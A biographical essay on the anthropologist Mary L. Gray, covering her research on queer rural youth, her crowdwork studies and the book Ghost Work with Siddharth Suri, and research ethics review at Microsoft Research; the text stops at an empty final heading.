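# Mary L. Gray: a career from queer media anthropology to Microsoft Research

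## Training and the years at Indiana University, 1992 to 2012

Mary L. Gray is an American anthropologist and media scholar who studies how everyday uses of technology change people's work, identity and rights. Her best-known book, *Ghost Work* (2019), written with the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, is about people paid to do tasks that software appears to do automatically. She spent more than a decade at Microsoft Research, received a MacArthur Fellowship in 2020, and left Microsoft in July 2026 to found the Resolve Institute, a research organisation that supports community-driven AI projects. Many online biographies still list her at Microsoft. According to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research centre on the internet and society, she is also a faculty associate there, a visiting research affiliate at MIT and still a member of the Indiana University faculty. Her career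 is interesting partly because she studied the hidden human work behind AI while employed by a company that builds it. Her earlier research was on queer teenagers in and around small Kentucky towns. Scholars in the field use "queer" for people whose sexuality or gender departs from the usual expectations.

### Three degrees

Gray graduated from the University of California, Davis, in 1992 with a double major in anthropology and Native American studies, according to UC Davis's *Alumna Mary Gray Named MacArthur Fellow* (2020). For her senior project, she studied the role of Alaska Native single mothers in subsistence economies, where households live largely by hunting, fishing and gathering. She earned an MA in anthropology at San Francisco State University in 1999, with a thesis on the stories queer young people tell about their lives, and a PhD in communication at the University of California,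 San Diego, in 2004.

Her first book, *In Your Face: Stories from the Lives of Queer Youth* (1999), came out in the same year as her MA and covered the same subject. *Out in the Country*, published ten years later, was her first research monograph, a book-length scholarly study of a single subject. People often mistake it for her first book.

All of this work uses ethnography, which is research by long first-hand observation of people's daily lives, usually combined with interviews. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star, one of Gray's two doctoral advisers, described fieldwork as "a kind of temporary membership" in *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice* (Star, 2002), written while Gray was a student in her department. The researcher joins a group for long enough to learn the nuances and history that its members never spell out, but stays enough of a stranger to notice what they take for granted.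 The researcher also studies both official procedures and informal habits, and treats neither as the natural way to do things.

Ethnographic fieldwork is slow because, as Gray said in the Social Science Research Council interview *Queer Perspectives on Digital Research*, "you have to build relationships with people, and people take time." She worried that universities now push graduate students to get in and out quickly and publish. She was also scathing about some work called "digital ethnography", which she thought often amounts to surveilling people's social interactions online. Gray thinks fieldwork is valuable for learning what an activity means to people and what conditions they do it under. She did not claim that it answers every question; finding out how many people do something requires counting.

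An anthropologist might take a doctorate in communication because the field borrows its methods from other disciplines and hires people trained in them. Communication departments study how people exchange meaning through speech, print, broadcasting and computer networks, and the institutions that run these media. Susan Leigh Star, one of Gray's two advisers, had trained as an ethnographer with the sociologist Anselm Strauss, held a PhD in the sociology of science and medicine, and had taught information science in Illinois before moving to San Diego, according to the biographical note *Susan Leigh Star*. The other adviser was Olga Vásquez, though Microsoft Research's profile *Mary L. Gray* names only Star as Gray's supervisor.

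Gray wrote her dissertation, *Coming of Age in a Digital Era*, about queer young people and their use of technology in small American towns. Van Deven (2009), in *Moonshine and Rainbows*, traced the research to Gray's time lobbying for rules to protect queer pupils from harassment in California's public schools. Gray gave a simpler motive in Autostraddle's *Mary Gray Knows What It Feels Like for Gay Kids*. She had grown up in a small town, had assumed she would need to leave for a different life, and was curious what staying would have been like. Her mentors thought the topic was career suicide. "You'll never find a job," they told her, as she recalled to the SSRC. An ethnography combining queer identity, youth, place and the internet was new and belonged to no single discipline. The SSRC's Sexuality Research Fellowship Program funded the work, and Gray said her only alternative was to take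 on a lot more catering jobs.

### Star on infrastructure and invisible work

Star studied things that most social scientists find dull, and she was cheerful about it. In the 1990s she and several other ethnographers founded the Society of People Interested in Boring Things, to which she contributed a study of how worm biologists use computers to keep track of their specimens. She argued that boring things are worth studying because decisions are built into them. Star wrote that anyone who studies a city but ignores its sewers and power supplies will miss much of how its benefits are distributed and who has the power to plan it.

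For Star, infrastructure is a relation between a thing and the people who do or do not work with it. She found the ordinary meaning, whatever other things run on, such as pipes, rails and cables, too shallow because the same object can be infrastructure for one person and something quite different for another. A blackboard is infrastructure to the teacher giving a lesson, but to the janitor it is a thing to clean. "One person's infrastructure is another's brick wall," as she put it. The graphics of a web page, for example, help a sighted reader and block a blind one.

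Star and her colleague Karen Ruhleder listed nine properties of infrastructure. It sits inside other structures and reaches beyond a single place or event. People can use it without reassembling it for every task, and they notice it mostly when it breaks. They learn it as part of joining a group, which is why newcomers struggle with it. It follows the group's working habits, embodies standards, and grows on top of older systems whose limits it inherits, as when optical fibre runs along old railway lines. It changes piece by piece, never all at once from the centre.

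The list came out of a project that went wrong. Between 1991 and 1994 Star and Ruhleder studied the Worm Community System, a computer system built for biologists who study a tiny worm and designed with their help. Most of the biologists they asked said they liked the system and found it easy to use, but most never signed on. Many chose simpler internet tools with fewer functions. Some claimed to use the system when they did not, and others used it in front of the evaluators and then went back to their familiar software. Star concluded that she and her colleagues had underestimated the problems of local infrastructure. The case also shows the value of fieldwork, since anyone relying on a satisfaction survey would have judged the system a success.

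Star's second idea concerns the labour that keeps infrastructure out of sight. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) compared the seeming magic of a compact disc with that of a good waiter, who clears a table so smoothly that the diners hardly notice. They wrote that there is "a lot of hard labor in effortless ease", and that such invisible work is often underpaid and has been largely neglected by theorists.

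*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) argues that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People judge that work has happened from indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and which indicators count depends on the setting and on negotiation. Star gave the example of software meant to support executives' decisions. Its designers tended to leave out secretaries, although secretaries make many of those decisions for their bosses. They usually left out janitors, cooks and temporary staff as well. Star called these overlooked workers "non-people", and pointed out that a system meant to support all the work in a place does not function if it omits some of the workers.

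She read paper forms the same way. A women's medical history form might have blanks for a maiden name and a husband's name, but no place to name any other partner the hospital should call in an emergency. Whoever drew up the form had decided, probably without thinking about it, which lives were normal.

Star did not think hidden work should simply be made visible, because she and Bowker had studied a group of nurses who were trying to classify everything they did. Hospitals took the nurses' work for granted while it went unrecorded; "we are thrown in with the price of the room," one said. But if the nurses recorded every task, accountants and insurers could break the job into small standard steps and pass some of them to cheaper staff. The nurses needed their work to be visible enough to be recognized, but not so visible that they lost all discretion over it.

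*Ghost Work* resembles the work of Star, who supervised Gray, but Gray has traced the connections in her own research to other sources. She told the SSRC that the common thread is the question of what makes people visible and able to act, and she repeatedly credited queer theory, which asks how societies come to treat some ways of living as central and others as marginal. In a 2019 talk, *Databite No. 119*, she said that most of her research questions before Microsoft had circled around "how do we become more or less seen?" Enthusiasts had promised that the internet would let everyone speak and be heard, and she said her background in anthropology and critical media studies made her ask when that was not true.

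### *Out in the Country*

For the 2009 book, Gray put that question to young people in small towns in Kentucky and just across its borders. Kazyak (2010), in a review of *Out in the Country*, reported nineteen months of fieldwork and interviews with 34 lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender young people; the listing for a talk Gray gave at Harvard in 2010 puts the fieldwork at two years. Participants were between 14 and 24 and mostly working class or poor. Gray told Autostraddle that she had mainly wanted people under 18 who did not have the means to leave. She challenged the assumption that a queer person must move to a city to live openly, which makes the countryside, in her phrase, America's "perennial, tacitly taken-for-granted closet". When a state representative said he didn't attend to gay issues because his district had no gay people, local college students collected 400 signatures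 to tell him otherwise. Gray found that queer life in these towns was easily disrupted, but she attributed this more to "infrastructural poverty" than to any special rural hostility. She also found that people managed their visibility from place to place. One group of young men peeled the rainbow sticker off their car whenever they drove through a particular county, and one of them told her that he was no less gay without it.

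The book's other main finding was that online and face-to-face life were intertwined. Members of a local group, the Highland Pride Alliance, performed in drag at the Wal-Mart and then posted the pictures on the group's website, which prolonged the event and widened its audience. AJ, a young trans man, kept a web journal where his mother, friends and strangers from an international network left comments. Gray called this use of media "supplemental" because it was an addition to local life rather than an escape from it. A study of this size in one region cannot show how common any of this was, and seven young women withdrew from the book, so it contains less about people like them. Kazyak, who admired the work, still wondered whether such public displays were the only way that rural young people expressed these identities. *Out in the Country* won the Ruth Benedict Prize from the Society of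 Lesbian and Gay Anthropologists in 2009, and a book award from the sexualities section of the American Sociological Association. Microsoft Research dates the second award to 2009, but a library catalogue entry for the book dates it to 2010.

Gray returned to the subject in 2016, when she co-edited *Queering the Countryside* with Colin Johnson and Brian Gilley. The essays in the collection dispute the idea that queer desire depends on city life for its meaning.

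### Indiana University

Gray's mentors were wrong about the job. She joined Indiana University in 2004, the year of her doctorate, according to the MacArthur Foundation. Siering reported in *Informatics Prof Is IU's 7th MacArthur Fellow* that an opening in the Department of Communication and Culture was "a perfect fit".

Her later posts at the university have to be pieced together from sources that don't date her moves, and author biographies often stay in use after they go out of date. She was an assistant professor when Autostraddle interviewed her about the 2009 book. A profile published by platform.coop, evidently written before the end of 2014, describes her as associate professor of Communication and Culture, with adjunct positions in American Studies, Anthropology and Gender Studies. The bookseller Schweitzer lists her in the university's Media School. A biographical sketch from CECentral,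 written no earlier than 2016, lists her appointment in the School of Informatics and Computing, with the Media School as one of her affiliations. The School of Informatics and Computing is now the Luddy School of Informatics, Computing, and Engineering, where Indiana University's page *Mary Gray* lists her as associate professor of informatics. The least reliable source is probably the retailer TextbookRush, whose entry for the 2016 essay collection still lists her as an assistant professor in Communication and Culture.

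Sources also differ slightly on Gray's affiliations at Indiana. The university's page lists three (Anthropology, Gender Studies and the Media School), while the Berkman Klein Center's more recent biography lists only anthropology and gender studies. Gray kept the Indiana post after joining Microsoft Research in 2012, and in 2020 the MacArthur Foundation described her as on research leave from it.

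During her Indiana years, Gray also held office in the American Anthropological Association, the main professional body for anthropologists in the United States. Microsoft Research reports that she served on the association's Executive Board, "was the Association's Section Assembly Convenor from 2006-2010", and co-chaired its 113th annual meeting. The Section Assembly brings together the leaders of the association's specialist groups. platform.coop dates her Executive Board service from 2008 to 2010, adds a seat on the Committee on Public Policy, and says she chaired the programme committee for the 2014 meeting in Washington, without mentioning a co-chair. The board dates may not conflict, since 2006 to 2010 may cover only her time as convenor.

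Gray had planned another study of young people as her next project. Culture Digitally's profile *Mary Gray* describes it as an ethnography of how young people with poor access to information use mobile media to think about social mobility. The next book she wrote, after moving to Microsoft Research, was about workers.

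## Microsoft Research and the work with Siddharth Suri, 2012 to 2019

In January 2012 Jennifer Chayes, who ran Microsoft Research New England in Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced that Gray would join the laboratory as a senior researcher. Two other internet scholars, Nancy Baym and Kate Crawford, joined with her. Chayes wanted social scientists and computer scientists to work together on the same questions. "We need to be asking why before we ask how," she wrote in Microsoft's announcement (2012). She also expected the new arrivals' research to inform Microsoft's product teams.

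danah boyd, a social media researcher who writes her name in lower case, had spent the previous three years bringing social scientists to the lab as visitors, interns and postdocs. In the Social Media Collective's *Nancy Baym, Kate Crawford, Mary L. Gray to Join Microsoft Research* (2012), she recalled the day the three recruits came back from a discussion with computer scientists and mathematicians about what "communication" means. The two sides use the word quite differently. The recruits were glowing, and boyd decided they belonged there.

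### Meeting Suri

Siddharth Suri is a computer scientist who runs experiments on how people behave. At Yahoo he had no undergraduates to use as subjects, so he and two colleagues moved their experiments onto Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's public marketplace for small paid online tasks. In one of them, workers rolled a die and earned 25 cents for each point they reported. Suri couldn't catch any individual liar, but he could see that the workers as a group reported too many fives and sixes. Whenever he presented this kind of research, someone in the audience would ask who the workers were. He would give the demographics, and five minutes later the same person would ask again, as he told the podcast episode Stats + Stories' *Who's Behind All These Gig Economy Jobs?*

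In about 2012, Gray came down from Boston and proposed an ethnography of the workers to Suri, who had just joined Microsoft in New York. He remembers answering, "Sure, let's do it! What's an ethnography?" Gray had been asking people who hired through these platforms what they knew about the workers, and their answers ranged from "I don't know" to "Why would I want to know that!?"

Gray and Suri divided the research by method. Gray would interview workers, and Suri would post tasks and measure what happened. Gray used Suri's data to decide where to conduct interviews, and he used her findings to decide what to measure. Gray told the SSRC that she used to defend ethnography as "small data" that fills the gaps left by big data, and that working with Suri taught her the value of measurement. She also said that learning another discipline had taken a lot of work over seven years, and that universities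 give people little reason to do it.

### How a task reaches a worker

Crowdwork is paid work split into tasks and offered online to a large pool of workers through an open call. A company that needs labels for a thousand photographs, called the requester, writes instructions, sets a price and posts the tasks through the platform's application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one piece of software use another. Workers search the site, claim tasks and submit answers, which the requester accepts or rejects. On MTurk, workers aren't paid for rejected answers. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, which is the share of past tasks that requesters accepted. Many requesters set a minimum rate, and a worker whose rate is in the low 90s can't take most tasks.

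A programmer can write code that automatically hires workers, checks their work and pays them. The requester sees a worker's identification number and answer, but not their age, sex or location, or whether they have friends who do the same work. *Crowdwork*, a set of slides by Gray and Suri, lists other features of an ordinary job that this work lacks, including colleagues, benefits and any chance of promotion.

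In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) use the term "ghost work" for human work that customers do not see because it reaches them through software that seems automatic. They imagine an Uber driver who shaves off his beard, so the software flags his account when his morning selfie no longer matches the photograph on file. A woman in Hyderabad, working against a timer, compares the two pictures and clicks "okay", and he picks up his passenger. By their figures, checks like this happen about 13,000 times a day in the United States.

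### Collaboration among crowdworkers

In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), Gray, Ali and colleagues used four platforms to test a common assumption among requesters and platform designers that crowdworkers worked alone. MTurk and Microsoft's Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) were marketplaces that left workers largely to themselves. UHRS got its workers through outside staffing firms. LeadGenius, a start-up that found sales contacts for businesses, gave workers a chat tool and paid some of them to supervise. Amara, a non-profit that captioned and translated video, put its translators in teams.

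The researchers collected 1,364 surveys from workers in India and the United States and interviewed 118 people, all in India. On MTurk they hid some survey invitations inside image-labelling and email-sorting tasks, because a survey posted by itself mostly attracts people who like surveys. Gray spent six months on the fieldwork, and two research assistants stayed for all eighteen months. They watched people work at home and went with them to cricket grounds, mosques and temples.

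They found workers cooperating in three ways: handling the paperwork of joining and getting paid, sharing news of good tasks and reliable requesters, and helping each other do the tasks. Joseph, a 22-year-old musician in Kerala, needed help with the paperwork because Amazon had turned down his application for an MTurk account over an old address on his identity papers. He bought an account from an agency, but it was soon suspended. Then he found a man on Facebook who lived two hours away and no longer used his own account. Joseph did the work, and the man deposited Amazon's paper cheques and passed on 80% of the money. Joseph's share came to about 20,000 rupees ($330) a month, and he bought his mother her first washing machine.

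Because Joseph couldn't prove his address to Amazon, he gave up a fifth of his earnings, around 5,000 rupees a month, to the man he called a "work friend". Gray and her co-authors count this arrangement as collaboration, but it could just as well be called rent.

To find out how common task sharing was, the team posted its own task on MTurk. Workers pinned their location on a map and said how they had found the task. Of the 4,856 responses, 41.3% came through online forums and 36.0% through searching the site. (This report uses the paper's total rather than the roughly 10,000 responses Suri remembered on the podcast.) The forums' share was 55.4% on days when more than 100 workers took part and 21.8% on quieter days.

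This is good evidence that workers tell each other about good tasks, but probably not that they do the same for ordinary ones. The map task paid 25 cents for less than a minute's work, or more than $15 an hour, which is the kind of offer people tell each other about. Gray and colleagues acknowledged that the result might depend on the particular task. Their evidence that workers help each other do the tasks is weaker. Only about 10% of survey respondents said they asked a forum, friend or relative when they didn't understand instructions. The interviews include vivid examples of such help, like a husband and wife who swapped UHRS tasks according to who was better at them, but they can't show how many people did the same.

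### Mapping the network

In the second study, *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) tried to count the connections directly. Amazon had no record of who talked to whom because workers talked elsewhere, so the researchers paid workers $1 to help draw the network. Each worker chose a nickname, answered some questions, and then paused to swap nicknames with any other workers they knew. To add a tie, a worker had to type in the other person's nickname, which kept people from claiming strangers as contacts. Microsoft Research's ethics board approved the experiment.

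The task drew 10,354 workers in August and September 2015, which the researchers considered close to a census of active MTurk workers. Of these, 1,389 (13.4%) had at least one tie, and there were 5,268 ties in all. Because each tie connects two workers, those with any ties had an average of about 7.6 (2 × 5,268 / 1,389). Their median was only 2, since a few workers with many contacts, including one with 321, raised the average. Across all 10,354 workers, the average was about one.

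That leaves 86.6% of workers with no reported tie. The first paper had described the supposedly independent crowd as really "a rich network of collaboration", which looks too strong for most people in this sample. Yin and colleagues conceded that a large percentage of workers appear to be independent. Suri (2016) limited the earlier finding to "the most active crowdworkers" in the abstract of a talk that August, *The Collaboration and Communication Networks Within the Crowd*. This narrower claim fits the data better, since connected workers were more likely to have been on MTurk for over a year and had an average approval rate of 98.6%, against 97.4% for the rest.

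A missing tie doesn't prove isolation, though. To record one, a worker had to reach an acquaintance during a ten-minute task, or come back later, and the acquaintance had to have done the task too. The researchers didn't pay extra for each tie because people might have added contacts they rarely spoke to, but the lack of a reward probably made the count too low. The task may also have inflated the count by prompting some workers to talk for the first time.

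Among workers with no ties, 55.5% said they regularly used at least one forum, where a person can read about good tasks without getting to know other workers. When the figures are combined, roughly one worker in eight had a recorded tie, nearly half had no tie but used a forum, and a little under 40% had neither. So most workers had some access to other workers' knowledge, but far fewer were demonstrably talking to each other.

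The sample also differed from the people Gray had met. About 88% of the workers were in the United States, and they communicated with each other overwhelmingly through forums. Among pairs of workers outside the country, 76.7% talked one to one, by phone, in person or by message, and they were more likely to chat about daily life. Interviews in India were therefore useful for discovering that workers cooperate, but they were a poor guide to how Americans do it.

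The network mattered to anyone using MTurk for research, as Suri did. Experimenters treat each response as independent, and companies often take the majority answer from several workers on the assumption that their mistakes will cancel out. If the workers have discussed the task, they may all make the same mistake. Connected workers may also have earned more, because they found the researchers' task sooner than others did, though the researchers called this a correlation.

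### *Ghost Work*

The 2019 book drew on five years of research and more than 200 interviews across the two countries. Its central argument is what Gray and Suri call the "paradox of automation's last mile". The last mile is whatever people can still do that software can't. Engineers build a system that handles most of a job, and hire people for the cases it gets wrong. The people's answers become training data, the software improves, and those tasks disappear. By then someone has thought of a more ambitious use for the software, which fails in new ways and needs new people. Because this cycle keeps repeating, Gray and Suri doubted that full automation would ever be reached.

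Gray and Suri didn't think the work was inherently bad. In their surveys, between 46% and 71% of workers on each platform gave money as their main reason for doing it, and the rest gave reasons such as gaining experience or being their own boss. Many compared it with shop and restaurant jobs that had unpredictable hours and long commutes. Anonymity also helped some workers. Lakshya, an engineer in Delhi who had been paralysed from the waist down in an accident, found work on UHRS after a year of rejections from employers. Kumuda, a woman from a lower caste in Tamil Nadu, earned about 25,000 rupees a month, mostly on MTurk, and became the highest earner in her town.

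The same anonymity makes it easy to treat workers badly. If a requester refuses to pay, the worker has almost nowhere to complain. Kirkus Reviews highlighted the finding that nearly a third of workers reported not being paid for completed work. Workers have no employment protections, and pay falls for everybody because requesters can usually find someone who will accept less. Gray and Suri use the phrase "algorithmic cruelty" for harm done by a system in which nobody is thinking about the worker.

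The book's evidence on pay is mixed. Gray and Suri say experienced workers can earn about as much per hour as they would in an ordinary service job. But Joan, the Houston woman whose story opens the book, had years of practice and made about $40 in a ten-hour day sorting offensive pictures, or about $4 an hour, when the federal minimum wage was $7.25.

Their estimate that around 20 million Americans do ghost work also needs care. They based it on a Pew Research Center survey, and Suri explained on the podcast that Gray had written the question, which asked broadly about work done through a website or phone app. That includes Uber drivers, whom passengers can see. The book's more technical definition, work managed through an API, also includes these drivers, but its title and argument are about people whom customers can't see. Other estimates that Gray and Suri cite, also for app-based work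 generally, range from 1.25 million to 10.73 million.

Gray and Suri mostly proposed giving ghost workers some of what employees already have. Publishers Weekly's *Ghost Work* (2019) listed benefits, unions, and clearinghouses where workers and employers could talk to each other. Kirkus mentioned a safety net and shared workspaces provided by companies. They also wanted companies to tell customers when people were doing the work. According to Harvard Law School's *The hidden labor supporting algorithms*, Gray was asked at a bookshop talk what would help soonest, and she said that people, especially employees of large technology companies, should demand universal healthcare. She thought economists had too much control over the debate, because how much a society values people's work is a political and moral question. Suri put more faith in requesters. He and his team had interviewed almost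 a hundred of them and found that most wanted to pay fairly but often didn't know what a fair wage was for, say, a programmer in Romania.

### Reception and the employer's platform

The book won Fordham University's McGannon Center prize for 2019. But a reviewer for Mind Matters, an online magazine about natural and artificial intelligence, argued in 2021 that most of the book's claims of injustice contradict its own reporting, rest on a misreading of the choices involved, or describe effects of poverty that aren't specific to ghost work. The reviewer also objected to giving these workers the protections of full-time staff, saying that those protections exist because employees work on the employer's premises.

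Part of this is fair, and Gray and Suri half concede it in the book when they write that people's willingness to put up with ghost work reflects how bad the alternatives are more than how good the work is. The argument about premises is weaker. It might explain why an office worker has a right to a safe building, but it has no bearing on whether someone at home should be paid for a task they finished.

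Gray had a different complaint, telling the SSRC that the book ended too soon, without discussing what people should do once they know these workers exist. She was also tired of hearing content moderators pitied for the images they look at. She said that some enjoy the work or take pride in cleaning up the internet, and that when the job is bad, the conditions are usually the reason.

Gray and Suri worked for Microsoft while studying UHRS, a Microsoft platform, which raises the question of whether they could study it fairly. Their jobs gave them access that few outsiders could get. UHRS supplied 684 of the survey respondents, more than any other platform, and they treat it as a stand-in for the internal systems that every large technology company maintains. They reported some unflattering findings, including that UHRS workers, like those on MTurk, had to guess what might get their accounts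 banned.

But there are gaps in the account of UHRS, which belonged to the researchers' own employer. The 2016 paper describes a promise to LeadGenius and Amara workers that the platforms' managers would not see their answers. It describes no such promise to UHRS workers, though this may only be an omission in the write-up. It also suggests that dividing UHRS workers among staffing firms has an upside, because it makes tasks needing independent answers easier to monitor. The book's introduction gives Joan's daily earnings on Amazon's platform but no figure for Kala, the Bangalore mother who does similar work on Microsoft's. It would be a stretch to read bias into any of these, but an outsider can't post a task on UHRS to check, as anyone could on MTurk.

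### The last mile in 2026

The book's examples have aged quickly. In 2019, Gray and Suri wrote that software had trouble telling a thumb from a penis, and that a search engine needed hundreds of labelled photographs to recognise a camelback couch. General-purpose AI models in 2026 can identify a couch without a special set of photographs. They can also caption a talk, translate it, and work out that "chick flick" is not obscene, which Kala had to ask her teenage sons about.

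One of the examples was wrong from the start. Gray and Suri say that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned by playing against its predecessor AlphaGo, which had trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero actually started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its engineers took out the human data and got a stronger program. Gray and Suri could still answer that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most work has neither.

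The paradox doesn't depend on any particular task, so it can still hold despite all of this. By the mid-2020s AI companies were paying doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade difficult answers, a job that hardly existed when AI systems were learning to recognise couches. This is what Gray and Suri predicted. But developers also use AI models to label data and grade other models' answers, so software does some of the new last-mile work too.

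The word "always" is the weak point in Gray and Suri's claim that trying to eliminate human labour always creates new tasks for humans. Gray also said of content moderation that "there is no route to automatically take them out of the loop". Neither statement gives a quantity, so a single remaining reviewer would be enough to make it true. A better test would be how many hours of human work go into a given service from one year to the next. Nobody was keeping that count in 2019, and Gray and Suri complained that official surveys could barely find these workers.

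Even if the total amount of work doesn't fall, it may go to different people. A cardiologist who grades a model's medical answers is doing last-mile work, but Kala, who fitted her tasks in between making meals and checking her children's homework, probably can't apply for that job.

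## Research ethics, Harvard and the MacArthur Fellowship, 2012 to 2020

While studying crowdworkers with Suri, Gray also worked on how Microsoft's researchers should treat the people they study. She founded Microsoft Research's ethics review programme in 2013 and, according to the Berkman Klein Center, chaired it for more than a decade. A year after the programme began, an experiment at Facebook made research ethics international news.

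### Why universities have review boards

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts, to protect the participants. Its members weigh the risks and check what the researcher will tell participants. They can demand changes or refuse permission.

American universities have these boards because of a series of medical scandals. Gray recounted this history in *When Science, Customer Service, and Human Subjects Research Collide. Now What?*, a 2014 essay for the blog Culture Digitally. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a physician at Harvard, published an account of 22 ethically questionable studies. In one of them, Saul Krugman deliberately infected children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, a New York state institution for children with intellectual disabilities. Krugman pressed poor families, who had nowhere else to send their children, to agree to the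 experiment to secure a place. He later won a prestigious medical prize and became president of the American Pediatric Society. Gray argued that it is hard for people to see at the time what will later look obviously wrong.

Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and the commission it created published the Belmont Report five years later. The report set out three principles: respect for persons, which in practice means informed consent; beneficence, or weighing risks against benefits; and justice, or sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. It also separated research from practice. A doctor who adjusts a treatment to help one patient is practising medicine, but testing the treatment to learn something general is research and needs a review.

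Federal research ethics rules depend largely on funding, so they apply to universities, which take federal grants, but not to most companies. Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* explained that Facebook didn't have to follow the rules because it took no federal research money and wasn't seeking approval for a drug or medical device.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds. Some saw fewer posts with positive words and others saw fewer with negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive posts and slightly more negative ones, and the opposite happened in the other group. Researchers at Cornell helped analyse the data, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in June 2014. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section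 of Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, critics objected mainly that participants had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's ordinary terms of service and that no third party had reviewed the ethics. The journal quickly published a rare "editorial expression of concern".

Gray addressed her essay to her "brothers and sisters in data science" and told them that "we are now, officially, doing human subjects research." She argued that researchers had been treating the internet as a pile of text to collect, when much of it is people talking to each other. She also thought the distinction between research and practice no longer worked, because a social media company has to test its product constantly and the same test can answer a scientific question. The Belmont Report could be less strict about doctors' everyday practice because doctors have a professional code and a continuing relationship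 with their patients, whereas data scientists often never speak to the people in their data. Gray concluded that the duties to those people should be the same whoever pays the researcher.

Gray suggested that Facebook could have emailed everyone afterwards with the results and the posts they had missed, and let them decide whether it could keep their data. She was sure that a few hundred thousand would have agreed, which may be optimistic. The computer scientist Amy Bruckman once entered online chat rooms, announced that she was recording for a study, and was thrown out of many of them. Almost nobody opted in when she asked them to, and nobody opted out when she offered that choice instead.

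Bruckman told this story on a panel that Gray organised at a Microsoft conference on 14 July 2014, two weeks into the uproar. Jeff Hancock of Cornell, one of the Facebook study's co-authors, agreed to take part. Gray (2014) recorded in *MSR Faculty Summit 2014 Ethics Panel Recap* that more than 100 people came and that the house rules included "not a 'gotcha!' session". Another panellist, Christian Sandvig, thought researchers were looking for the wrong kind of harm. He compared the case with an old psychology experiment in which a professor hid in a toilet stall with a periscope and timed men at the urinals. The experiment physically hurt nobody, but it greatly upset some of the men and damaged the field's reputation. Sandvig proposed involving participants in designing the research, since they decide what is creepy.

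In *Untangling research and practice*, Gray's colleague danah boyd argued that researchers had concentrated on consent forms and the lack of company review boards, when the public's anger came from a growing discomfort with "big data". She wanted an approach to ethics that treats corporate and research practices alike. Gray's essay is closer to this view than it might seem. Gray asked readers to drop the "legalistic, officious discussion of consent" and talk about trust. She didn't think IRBs were the best source of good ethics, although she was building an IRB herself.

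### The programme at Microsoft Research

According to Microsoft Research, the programme gives guidance, training and reviews to Microsoft teams planning academic research that involves people or data about them. In a talk, *Disrupting IRB* (2015), Janice Tsai, a privacy manager at Microsoft, described how the company developed its review system. The developers surveyed 358 research papers to see what methods researchers on the web were using, built a system for submitting studies, tested it with 14 users, and compared it with the federal regulations.

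A study goes through ethics review before it starts. Gray said in 2020 that the only other check was a security review for researchers who wanted to release software. Gray co-wrote a paper on an experiment that mapped connections among MTurk workers, and the laboratory's own ethics board reviewed that experiment. University IRBs handle this kind of overlap between researchers and reviewers by having members sit out reviews of their own projects.

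Since 2017 the programme has included an IRB registered with the Office for Human Research Protections, the federal office that oversees research on people. Registration puts a board on a public federal list, but it isn't an accreditation and doesn't mean the government has endorsed the board's decisions.

Gray called Microsoft's review board "the only federally registered institutional review board in a tech setting" in UCI School of Social Sciences' *Communicating and Community-Building* (2020), a public conversation at the University of California, Irvine. The biographies published by Microsoft and the Berkman Klein Center use the vaguer phrase "of its kind". All three versions come from Gray or institutions she belonged to. Even if the claim is right, other companies' studies may still be reviewed, because a company can hire an independent board or rely on a university partner's.

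### What an in-house board cannot guarantee

In her 2014 essay, Gray wrote that a study's risks and benefits should be weighed by a committee with "nothing to be gained by approving or denying" it. A committee inside Microsoft can't fully meet that standard, because Microsoft gains from its researchers' work. Universities have a milder version of the same problem, since they want grants. Federal rules require every IRB to include at least one outsider. Microsoft's public page on the programme doesn't list the board's members or the number of studies they have turned down, so it is little help in judging their independence.

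The programme also covers only academic research. Its description does not include a product team changing a feature for millions of people to see whether they click more, though that is much like what Facebook did.

In *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), Michael Bernstein and colleagues pointed out another gap in IRBs in general. Federal rules tell IRBs to consider risks to the people in a study and to leave out the long-range effects of applying its results. A board could therefore approve an experiment that is safe for its participants but leads to a harmful surveillance tool. Bernstein and colleagues praised Microsoft's programme for taking "a more expansive view", which they said was rare.

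Gray told the Irvine audience that what is good for a company and what its technology could do for the world are in constant conflict, and that the job is to keep pointing this out. She also wanted journals and conferences to insist that "nothing gets published without some version of an ethics review", and to ask what the review involved, so that a company couldn't pass off a legal or public relations check as ethics.

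This would give universities some power over companies that want academic respectability. But it wouldn't affect companies that are willing to keep their results private, and it might lead more companies to do so. During the Facebook uproar, the bioethicist Eric Meslin warned that too much criticism could "drive research underground". For products, Gray called for public oversight, with deliberation before anyone builds them. She used the example of facial recognition to argue that once a technology exists, it is too late for a serious conversation about it.

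Nina Medvedeva, a PhD student at the University of Minnesota, asked Gray about Google, whose AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru had just lost her job in a dispute over a paper. Gray replied that Microsoft Research doesn't vet its researchers' papers, but specified that she was speaking about the laboratories she knew. She thought censorship in companies was usually subtle, and suggested looking for subjects that are consistently missing from what a company publishes.

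She had also seen review boards hinder good research. For her work on queer teenagers, she had wanted permission to interview people under 18 without their parents' consent, but found few precedents. She said that many graduate students avoided the long review by studying only adults, and she called the resulting lack of research on young people "a failure of institutions". According to CE Central, a separate strand of her research examines how ethics and compliance procedures shape ideas about who is vulnerable and what is risky.

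In 2016 Gray gave a keynote at the annual conference of Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research (PRIM&R), an organisation for people who work in research ethics. She asked them to help set "an 'ethical North Star'" for computer scientists who had begun to study social life, according to PRIM&R's *An Interview with AER16 Keynote Speaker Dr. Mary L Gray*. She joined its board of directors soon afterwards.

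### Harvard and the governor's council

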